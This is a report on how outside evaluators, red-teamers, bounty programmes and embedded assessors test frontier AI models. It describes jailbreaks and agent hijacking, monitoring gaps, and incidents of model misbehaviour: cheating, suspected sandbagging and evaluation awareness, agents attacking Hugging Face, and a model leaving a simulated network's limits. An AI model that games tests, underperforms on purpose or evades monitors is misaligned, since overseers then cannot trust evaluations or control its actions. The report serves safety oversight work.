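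Evaluators also have to check for results that understate a model's abilities. A model may fail a task because a file is missing, because the scoring is unfair, or because it refuses. It may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by letting it know that high scores might lead the developer to block its release or remove its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those runs its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none of the runs without that threat. Its correct answers are therefore weaker evidence that it doesn't sandbag, and Apollo could discover this only because OpenAI let it read the reasoning.

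METR was cautiously reassured by the misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol. The cheating was easy to see, and OpenAI had found and reported other incidents, which suggested that the company would also notice something worse. METR warned that a future model with a cleaner record could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators can't tell from a pre-release test whether a model is behaving well or hiding its misbehaviour, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems. METR had argued in January 2025 that pre-release testing was not an adequate basis for managing AI risk. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were also warning, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI research had become harder to measure.

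### When the developer supplies the guidance

OpenAI has an interest in how others test its models. It gives evaluators instructions for getting the best performance, asks them to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its programming agent, and hopes that its guidance will influence national and international standards. A critic could reasonably object that OpenAI influences the results by writing the instructions.

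In tests of dangerous abilities, the developer's instructions on elicitation mostly work against its immediate interest, because better elicitation makes the model look more dangerous. A developer that wanted a low score could say nothing and let the evaluator struggle with unfamiliar software. The developer also knows things that outsiders would take weeks to discover, such as which settings the model needs for long tasks. An evaluator with ten days who refused this help on principle would probably produce a worse test.

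The objection is stronger for comparisons and safeguard tests. OpenAI suggests Codex as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents, but it developed Codex for its own models, which may perform better in it than rival models do. OpenAI also warns that an overly generous budget can exaggerate how likely or severe a weakness in the safeguards is. That is true, but a developer could use the same argument to dismiss an inconvenient attack. The developer's instructions may also omit a dangerous use that nobody at the company has thought of.

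Evaluators can deal with much of this by running the test in both the developer's harness and their own, then publishing both scores. For a claim about what the model can do, the higher valid score should count. If the model scores higher in the evaluator's harness, the developer's guidance was incomplete, which is worth knowing before release. Selective information is harder to correct for. METR could check how it had set up GPT-5.6 Sol, but readers cannot check the unpublished scores that helped settle its conclusion.

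### Reporting and the decision to release

The evaluator normally sends preliminary results to the developer first. The developer's safety staff compare them with their own results, its lawyers check the text for secrets, and a summary goes into the system card. OpenAI recommends that reports state the claim, the model version, the tools and budget, the elicitation methods, and the checks for cheating and other distortions. These details let readers tell a thorough test from a brief one.

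Developers have varying control over what outside evaluators publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published. METR understood informally that these teams would check only for confidential material, and said it had changed no conclusion because of their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". For Opus 5.5, METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version.

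Late results are unlikely to change a release. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the launch. That left OpenAI enough time to tighten a filter, but hardly enough to retrain the model. A developer that wants to be able to act on the results can leave time between the end of testing and the announcement.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that METR and another organisation, Frontier Design, tested the model before release. The model's system card stated that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. Six weeks after the release, METR estimated from an 11-week study inside the company that progress had nearly doubled in speed.

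The pre-release conclusion may still have been right, because the estimate was uncertain and METR did not attribute all of the acceleration to AI. According to thezvi, the estimate in the Opus 5.5 system card was already at least 1.5 times. The longer study also covered more. The Indian Express reported that the acceleration came from unreleased models, three of which had finished training between July and October. In ten days with Opus 5.5, METR could learn how well that model did research tasks, but much less about what stronger models were doing inside the company.

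### Testing by governments

Government institutes also test models before release. In August 2024, the US institute that is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. That December, it and its British counterpart published a joint test of OpenAI's o1. These agreements are voluntary and give neither institute the power to stop a release.

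The tests had become a regular part of major launches by 2026. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 includes biological and cyber tests by the US centre, and cyber tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Irregular, a security company. Anthropic gave both government bodies access to Claude Opus 4.6, though the US centre had only a week. Despite their official status, the two bodies have not had much more time than other evaluators.

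Outside evaluation is harder when the developer is still changing the model, as OpenAI was with GPT-5.5. The British institute judged it the most capable model so far on individual cyber tasks and, with six hours of expert work, found a way round its safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, reported that the institute could not verify the final configuration. It argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and that no developer should make that decision alone.

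The first part of this criticism is hard to rebut. An evaluator who finds a fault should be able to test the repair, and the developer could have ensured this by waiting a few days. This doesn't mean the repair failed, and OpenAI had other protections, including account monitoring. Whether governments should also approve releases is a separate question, but an institute with three working days and no access to the final version would have a poor basis for deciding.

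### Testing by a rival

Other developers are among the few organisations with enough skill and computing power to test an advanced model thoroughly. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment and safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of their external safeguards for the tests and published the results in August.

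OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the Claude models to help with simulated misuse, but that o3 behaved at least as well as Claude overall. Both companies published unflattering results about their own models, which makes the findings easier to believe.

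All the models were already public, so the exchange did not inform any decision to release them. Doing the same before release would be harder, because each company would learn what its competitor was about to sell. A rival also gains from finding faults, although two companies that test each other repeatedly might become lenient to avoid retaliation. Staff who know one family of models well may not know how to get the best performance from another. Such an exchange is most useful for trying unfamiliar tests on released models, when there is more time and less to keep secret.

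### The complaint of 2024

Critics complained in 2024 that AI companies barely used outside evaluators, and at the time they had good grounds. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists no METR evaluations involving a company between the tests of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 and one of GPT-4o in August 2024. It lists six such evaluations for 2025 and two for 2026 as of late September. METR was also spending time on risk reports and longer studies in 2026.

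The complaint no longer fits OpenAI and Anthropic, whose major releases now usually get some outside testing. It still applies to the depth of that testing. Evaluators often get only days, mostly with black-box access, and the developer may change the model or its safeguards after they finish. Outside testing is also uneven across the industry. On METR's list from those years, every evaluation with company involvement was of an OpenAI or Anthropic model. METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' help, but the models were already publicly available to download, so its findings came too late to affect their release.

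## Red-teaming by vendors, governments and the public

Besides measuring what a model can do, outsiders attack the safeguards meant to prevent misuse, looking for two main kinds of failure. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it should refuse. In agent hijacking, also called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent reads during a task, and the agent follows them. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, says hijacking works because current agents generally take in trusted instructions and outside data as a single input.

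Safeguards can fail in more ways than one team would think of, so it helps to have many testers. If each tester has a 2% chance of finding an obscure flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 18% with ten testers and 87% with a hundred. These figures hold only if the testers don't share blind spots, so a developer needs a variety of testers as well as a large number.

### Who takes part and on what terms

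Developers get this help in six main ways, though the terms vary from one programme to the next.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they know | Pay | What they tend to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted firm | Professional red-teamers | The goal and whatever the contract allows | Fee | Routes through the whole product |
| Recruited experts | Specialists in fields such as medicine, law or biology | Priority areas, existing safeguards, how to record results | Compensation from the developer | Errors and dangers that need subject knowledge to recognise |
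| Government team | Staff with AI, security or weapons expertise | Sometimes the design of the safeguards | Government salaries | Complex attacks that combine several flaws |
| Prize contest | Anyone who meets the rules | The target behaviour and the scoring | Prizes for the best entries | Many variations and some new attacks |
| Bug bounty | The public or approved applicants | The published scope | A reward for each accepted flaw | Specific faults that staff can reproduce |
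| Unpaid report | Users, journalists, researchers | Public information | None | Faults that appear in everyday or unexpected use |

A contracted firm usually has the broadest task. OpenAI, quoted in ITPro, instructs such testers to behave as "a determined and well-resourced adversary might" and try to get past every defence. This can expose gaps between safeguards that each work well when tested alone.

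*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI has worked with recruited experts since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. The company's staff set the first priorities because they have seen the early test results, and the experts then narrow or widen those priorities. OpenAI wanted people who knew natural science and cybersecurity for GPT-4, while experience of misinformation and bias mattered more for DALL-E 3.

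OpenAI also has to choose which version of a model to give testers. Findings from an early version may be out of date once the safeguards are in place, while testing a later version shows which dangers remain. Testers who use the finished product behave more like customers, but those with direct programming access can test in bulk.

Some of the most useful findings did not involve an attack. For example, experts testing GPT-4o's speech features found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice by accident. OpenAI then built safeguards and detection tests for this. Ahmad and colleagues also list drawbacks of using experts. Testers may suffer from repeated exposure to disturbing material, and those with research or business interests gain an advantage from seeing a model early.

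The instructions given to testers influence what they find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and gave them to an AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models. Instructions that named the risk very broadly or very precisely produced more successful attacks than those in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they defined the harm.

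The attackers were AI models, so the experiment is weak evidence about how people respond to instructions. Whether or not people respond the same way, the instructions also limit which harms an exercise can reveal, as Feffer and colleagues point out. If a developer asks testers only about physical harm and reports that they found little psychological harm, readers need to see the instructions to know why.

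### Government teams and mixed skills

In July 2025, CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on websites and in other software. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the CAISI team used early access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities that, in certain circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

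CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. It then found it could get past those protections by combining these conventional flaws with agent hijacking. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report.

The case is a good reason to put different specialists on the same team. A conventional security tester might have found the two flaws and dismissed them as harmless, while an expert in hijacking might not have found them at all. If two vendors had reported separately, OpenAI could have received two findings that seemed minor and given neither much priority. A developer that uses separate vendors can reduce this risk by letting them see each other's results and asking whether the flaws they found could be combined.

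This is only one case, however, and the details come from OpenAI. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, confirms in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) that the work led to security improvements, but refers readers to the companies for specifics. CAISI also found the flaws in a product that customers were already using. Early access helped CAISI understand the system but did not lead to a fix before launch.

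From May 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute tried to break the safeguards against biological misuse in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and it continued through both launches. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check for misuse. OpenAI also stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. The two teams met about once a week. The institute found new weaknesses as OpenAI fixed earlier ones, and wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

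Real attackers would not have had this access, so some of the flaws would have been much harder for them to find. It let a small team work quickly, but the number of reports does not measure how exposed the product was in practice. By the end, the institute needed sophisticated methods to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works across a range of forbidden questions, and it set off many alerts while developing it. OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned an ordinary user who tried the same thing. However, stronger safeguards on one product may not protect the next. The institute later got past GPT-5.5's safeguards too.

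VentureBeat reported that OpenAI also recruited 16 researchers with relevant doctorates to test ChatGPT Agent for biological risks, and that 16 of their submissions exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. Tests like these can go wrong. In a UK government test described by OpenAI, one of the company's models acted outside the limits of a simulated network.

### What contests and bounties have found

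Contests produce very large numbers of attacks. In spring 2025, the UK institute sponsored a month-long contest to make AI agents misbehave, with support from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Gray Swan (2025), the company that ran it, counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes against 22 models, for $171,800 in prizes, or less than $3 per success. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), AI systems judged each attempt first, with human experts available for appeals.

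Contestants can reuse an idea many times, so the 62,000 successes are not 62,000 separate flaws. The success rate, about 3.4%, is also a poor measure of safety. A contestant who tries a thousand small variations that all fail lowers the rate without making any model safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when such rates can count as measurements of a system's safety.

In another Gray Swan contest, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeded at least once against every model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. Organisers who want to reuse attacks in later tests should therefore include the most robust models available.

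Many people who enter a red-teaming contest are unlikely to find a difficult flaw. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest with 504 registrants, of whom 217 took part. About 98% of participants solved the first task, but only 34% of them, or roughly 15% of all registrants, solved the last.

For some problems, testers mainly need ordinary experience. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a national exercise in late 2024 in which members of the public tested three models. The non-profit Humane Intelligence organised it with the US standards agency. In a similar exercise in Singapore, testers looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages. A developer could hardly employ people with all that local knowledge.

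A bug bounty pays for individual flaws and usually stays open longer than a contest. OpenAI started one for conventional security flaws in April 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI had accepted 14 vulnerabilities by the next day and paid an average of $1,287.50, although most rewards were between $200 and $300. By March 2026 the programme had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities (ThreatCluster, *OpenAI Launches Safety Bug Bounty Program to Address AI Abuse Risks*), or about 12 a month.

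That month, OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause harm but aren't conventional security flaws. It covers hijacked agents, leaks of company information, and ways for users to evade account restrictions. The top reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. A reported hijacking must work at least half the time. This rule spares staff from investigating accidents they can't reproduce, but it excludes some dangerous flaws. An attack that works 5% of the time would succeed about 500 times if an attacker tried it on 10,000 users.

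The Safety Bug Bounty does not cover jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles in private programmes for particular harms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get the model to answer five questions about biological dangers without setting off its moderation system. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward. Applicants need approval and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. The secrecy is reasonable because a working jailbreak could help someone cause serious harm, but it means the public cannot judge how often the testers succeed.

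### From a finding to a fix

The developer first has to reproduce the failure, which may take many attempts. If an attack works 5% of the time, staff need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. OpenAI therefore asks its red-teamers to record the exact exchange, the type of problem, how serious it seems and how they reached that judgement.

Staff then rank the finding by how much harm it could cause, how many people it could affect and how easily an attacker could use it. Sometimes they must first decide whether the model did anything wrong. Ahmad and colleagues say that some findings fall outside every existing policy, so OpenAI has to write a new policy or change how it wants the model to behave. An outside tester can argue that a response is harmful, but the developer decides what to do about it.

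The repair depends on the cause. After the UK institute's reports, OpenAI changed some of its software, corrected how it enforced certain rules, and trained some classifiers further. A software fault may take a day to fix, as in the CAISI case. Aurascape (2025), a security company, says it reported a different flaw in ChatGPT's agent feature on 4 August 2025, and that OpenAI confirmed it the same day and patched it within two weeks. Retraining a model may take longer and can create new faults, so staff should rerun the older tests afterwards. Ideally, the person who found the flaw also tries to break the repaired version.

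Finally, the developer adds the finding to its automatic tests, so a few weeks of expert work can improve the testing of every later model. One example rarely makes a good test, because a model could learn to refuse that exact request and still accept a close variation. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI gave GPT-4 the red-teamers' prompts and had it write more of the same kind. A classifier then checked whether the system refused each request or rewrote it safely. Microsoft did something similar with Bing Chat, its early AI search assistant, by expanding examples from weekly red-teaming into much larger tests, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2023).

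### New attacks and repeated tests

The testing of ChatGPT Agent shows why a developer needs both repeated tests and an open-ended search. OpenAI ran automatic tests of known jailbreak methods on ChatGPT Agent and its earlier model o3. ChatGPT Agent responded safely in 98.7% to 99.6% of cases, depending on the type of harm, and o3 scored almost the same. CAISI and the UK institute still found new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, because they looked for weaknesses that the automatic tests didn't cover.

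Developers are well placed to repeat tests because their staff have every checkpoint, can run thousands of prompts overnight and can keep the test set secret. Running 1,000 known attacks on 20 checkpoints takes 20,000 attempts, which a computer can do routinely, so assigning experts to it would waste their time. Outsiders are better placed to search for new problems because they don't share the staff's assumptions about how the product works or who will use it.

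Automation is making this division less clear. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, which learned to defend themselves at the same time. On scenarios from a public hijacking contest held in late 2025, GPT-Red succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, according to ThreatCluster's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-Red* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) says that existing red-teaming methods don't scale and have become a bottleneck. OpenAI used GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6.

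These are OpenAI's own figures, and part of the gap may come from computing power. GPT-Red could try an attack on its target, study the response and improve the attack before submitting it. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to produce a single attack without testing and revising it, it did about as well as the human testers. GPT-Red also worked on scenarios in which people had already set the goal of the attack and where it would be placed. CAISI, by contrast, succeeded by combining hijacking with a kind of flaw outside such scenarios.

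GPT-Red is still strong evidence that a developer no longer needs a crowd to find variations on a familiar attack. It also worked in some settings it had not seen in training, including an AI-run vending machine. Outsiders will probably be most useful for inventing new kinds of attack, testing products in unfamiliar languages and professions, and questioning the rules the company gives its automated attacker.

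### Reports from uninvited researchers

People who use a model without any contract or invitation to test it find many of its flaws. In the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025) estimated that AI systems had reached about a billion people, and said that no company's testers were likely to speak all their languages fluently. He argued that outsiders who find a flaw usually keep quiet, email one company or post it on social media. Keeping quiet leaves the flaw in place. Emailing one company can leave others exposed, because similar models often share the same weakness, and posting the flaw publicly may reveal it to attackers.

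*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a proposal by 34 authors, including people from universities, security companies and AI developers. Researchers would use a standard form to record which system they tested and when, how to reproduce the flaw, and how often it occurs. Developers would pay for reports of a wider range of flaws than conventional security bounties cover. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to every company that might need to act, and delay publication while those companies fixed the flaw.

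The proposal also includes legal protection, because a researcher may have to break a company's terms of service to test its model, for example if the terms forbid collecting answers automatically. Under a "safe harbour", the developer promises not to sue people who follow its published rules for research. Conventional security researchers often have this protection already. In an early disclosure policy, OpenAI promised it for good-faith work on the company's websites, servers and other infrastructure, but didn't list model behaviour among the things people could test. A researcher who probed a model for bias or dangerous advice could not safely rely on that promise.

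Under the plan, a developer might receive a flood of poor reports, and people with bad intentions could claim to be researchers. A central collection of unrepaired flaws would also attract thieves. Clear rules and a standard form would help with the first two problems, and the centre could limit how long it kept sensitive details. A company's promise also can't stop another company from suing.

Developers have adopted parts of the plan. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty covers flaws beyond conventional security, as Longpre and Appel wanted, but leaves out many kinds of bad output. Shared reporting has moved more slowly. In March 2026, companies and other groups were still asking the US standards agency for a common database of AI vulnerabilities, according to the Technology Policy Institute (2026). CSET's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) notes the launch of FLARE-AI, a centralised, crowdsourced platform. Its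 value will depend largely on whether developers accept and act on its reports.

### Whether contests are mainly publicity

Critics suspect that red-teaming is partly for show. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) asked in its subtitle whether red-teaming was "security theater", and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reported concern that some exercises serve appearances more than protection. Weedon's *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* (2025) applied the criticism to OpenAI's $500,000 contest of August 2025.

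The contest invited people to find new flaws in gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's downloadable models. Each team could submit up to five findings, with the material needed to reproduce them. OpenAI wanted examples of deception, cheating on tasks and deliberate underperformance, among other things. Weedon welcomed the invitation to outsiders but objected that the contest put little emphasis on known harms, such as misinformation and abusive images. She also wanted OpenAI to explain how the results would affect its decisions.

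The timing supports the critics. The contest opened on 5 August, the day OpenAI released the model, so nothing the contestants found could have delayed the release. OpenAI also couldn't fix copies that people had already downloaded. Both OpenAI and the winners did get publicity. Holistic AI, for example, used its top-ten place to promote its own product for managing AI risks.

Contests can draw in people whom a developer would not have thought to hire. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), from a German research centre, reports more than 5,900 participants and over 600 ranked teams. The centre's team studied weaknesses in safeguards that depend on a model's reasoning, and this work could help OpenAI and others design later models. CAISI receives data from the Gray Swan hijacking contest to improve its tests. Skilled people may take part because of the prizes and publicity.

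The charge is therefore fair about the timing of OpenAI's contest but too broad for contests in general. A ranking of the best entries doesn't show how many flaws were real or what the developer did about them. A developer could answer the critics by holding the contest before release, on a model it still controls, and then publishing how many distinct flaws it confirmed, how many it repaired, and whether the finders could break the repaired version.

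## Evaluators embedded inside the developer

Red-teamers and pre-release evaluators mostly examine models that have finished or nearly finished training. But some risks depend on how the company trained the model, what its staff use it for and how closely they monitor it. Someone who can only send the model questions learns little about these factors, while embedded evaluators, who work inside the company and usually in its offices, can examine them directly.

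### Risks that depend on what happens inside

Apollo Research studies "subversion", which means a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment, or the controls on them. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that a developer must be able to make four claims to continue safely: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, the model has never attempted it during internal use, and monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. An outsider with the finished model can run the tests. But evaluators need the training tasks and scores to check what training rewarded, and the developer's own records and monitors to check how the model behaved during internal use.

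Tests of the finished model are also becoming harder to trust. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the main limits of these tests. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to more than 20% during one stage of its training. An evaluator who has only the final model can see that the rate is high but can't trace the rise to particular training tasks.

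The danger a model poses inside the company depends on what it can access. AI agents there may have fewer restrictions than the public product, and may have access to the company's code, its training systems or the files that make up the model itself. A developer can publish figures about its controls, but outsiders may misread them. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its agents' activity went unmonitored, yet the monitors that read a model's reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which its agents attacked Hugging Face. Someone inside the company could have asked which activity was unmonitored.

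A developer could build a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test remotely. But the outsiders would struggle to verify that the copy was accurate, and it would soon be out of date because staff keep changing the models, tools and permissions. Remote access also means sending credentials over the internet, where a thief could use them. An evaluator's access is easier to protect when they work on a company laptop in a company office.

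### Seven design questions

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, sets out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators have to settle. It focuses on risks from the developer's own use of AI.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; security controls and permissions; model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
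| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the access of an employee who does similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
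| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree all four in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the assessment took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | No set person, a senior safety employee, the board or a similar body, or a government | The senior employee, then the board; later also a government if these fail |

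For monitoring, evaluators would check whether the monitors cover the activity that matters, whether they detect harmful behaviour, and whether someone reviews alerts in time. A weakness at any of these points lowers the overall protection. Suppose monitors cover 90% of harmful actions and detect 80% of those they cover, and staff review 70% of the resulting alerts in time. The company would then respond in time to only about 50% of harmful actions, but an evaluator who tested only the monitor's accuracy would report 80%.

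Evaluators of security controls would ask whether agents have only the tools, computing power and passwords they need. They could also tell a capable model to try to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. Nobody appeared to have tried this kind of assessment inside a developer by September 2026. Evaluators of alignment could test checkpoints, look for training tasks that reward cheating, and ask the company's researchers whether their methods will still work in three, six and twelve months. A sample of the training tasks may be enough, and would reveal less than the full set.

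Evaluators need all three kinds of information because each can correct the others. A written policy may require a review of every alert, the staff may admit that they skip some, and the logs may show how many. Gathering each kind also has drawbacks. Attacks on live monitors can set off false alarms, although staff can filter these out by labeling the evaluators' activity. Employees may speak less freely in front of evaluators, or move sensitive discussions to places the evaluators can't see.

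The argument for a continuous presence is that internal systems change too fast for occasional visits. US nuclear plants already have at least two resident inspectors each, and the national bank regulator keeps examiners inside banks with more than $500 billion in assets. If a developer decides when to invite evaluators, it may choose moments when it expects good results. Regularly scheduled visits give it time to prepare, and visits triggered by incidents rely on the developer to report them. Permanent evaluators may grow too close to the staff, but colleagues who work elsewhere can reduce this risk by reviewing their findings.

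The agreement should let evaluators ask for further access when they find something unexpected. The developer could refuse only for a specific reason, which it would have to share with them. To protect their independence, evaluators could rotate between assignments and wait before taking a job at a company they had assessed. If the developer promised not to sue over work within the agreed limits, evaluators would be less likely to soften a conclusion out of fear.

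The paper considers an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned that the assessment had taken place. Such a clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but the company would be most tempted to use it after a bad result. The paper recommends that developers have no power to block a report, only a narrow right to remove sensitive information. Evaluators would say whether the removals affected their conclusions, and the developer would publish its plans for responding to their recommendations.

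The paper acknowledges three main drawbacks. Evaluators may learn trade secrets, sometimes by accident. They may also discover misconduct that damages the company's reputation or exposes it to legal action. Both sides must also provide staff, and evaluators have far fewer to spare. While assessments remain voluntary, companies that refuse them avoid these drawbacks. The paper concludes that the benefits substantially outweigh the drawbacks. This is plausible, but the paper draws on only two short engagements.

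### The early engagements

In March 2026, METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic, attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own agents. The work examined what the monitors covered and how well they detected harm, but METR doesn't report testing how staff handled the alerts. It was a single visit, with only a tentative plan for another. METR also describes no formal procedure for escalating a finding if Anthropic declined to act.

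The next engagement followed an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, went to OpenAI to investigate how the agents had behaved. They had planned two days on site, but earlier versions of their report left questions open, so OpenAI agreed to two more visits, for a total of six days. The evaluators could ask how OpenAI had put the data together, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts.

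The evaluators still could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. At five seconds an entry, one person would need about 1,700 hours to read just the message board. The evaluators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used about $400,000 of computing credits. OpenAI could redact almost anything that was not already public.

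METR and Redwood ran a separate pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the building. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it.

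The assessments of monitoring at both companies found weaknesses the developers had not known about. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators had agreed not to disclose redactions independently, so readers of the summary couldn't tell what OpenAI had removed.

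### Anthropic's tiers and OpenAI's pilots

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting evaluators with ongoing access. Sam Altman, his counterpart at OpenAI, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The two companies have since set up quite different programmes.

Anthropic's programme for outside evaluators, announced on 15 October, has three tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only organisation in the highest tier, and six of its staff have company laptops, desks and access to internal tools. Earlier in October, Anthropic had named Accenture, a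 consultancy it also does business with, as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will look for subversion. METR will search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and will set its own priorities there. METR has also reached a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitors again. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work, so Goodfire is closer to a vendor than an independent evaluator, although it too will publish findings.

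The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with OpenAI's general terms and the more detailed ones it agreed with Apollo.

| Programme | Scope | Systems open | Contact with staff | Duration | Redaction | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Models, safety practices, incidents and risk management | Internal tools, much as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Ongoing | Narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design | No approval needed; METR can describe redactions and say whether it finds them justified |
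| OpenAI: general terms | Alignment and safeguards in training and internal use | Whatever each task needs, such as checkpoints, code, data and monitors | Discussions with the staff responsible for the work | A first phase, with more engagements to follow | Confidential information | Findings, after redaction |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods | Relevant code, data, training results and checkpoints | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | Four months, with a team of six | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports; Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

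Press accounts differ over how much OpenAI can remove from Apollo's reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Apollo says OpenAI "may request redactions of confidential information". The evidence for a conclusion can be confidential, so Apollo might have to publish a criticism without the facts that would convince a sceptic. But it could tell readers that information had been redacted, which METR and Redwood could not do after their summer pilot.

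Apollo can publish information from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it in some other way. For example, if an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo might establish this from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

### Whether OpenAI has kept its promise

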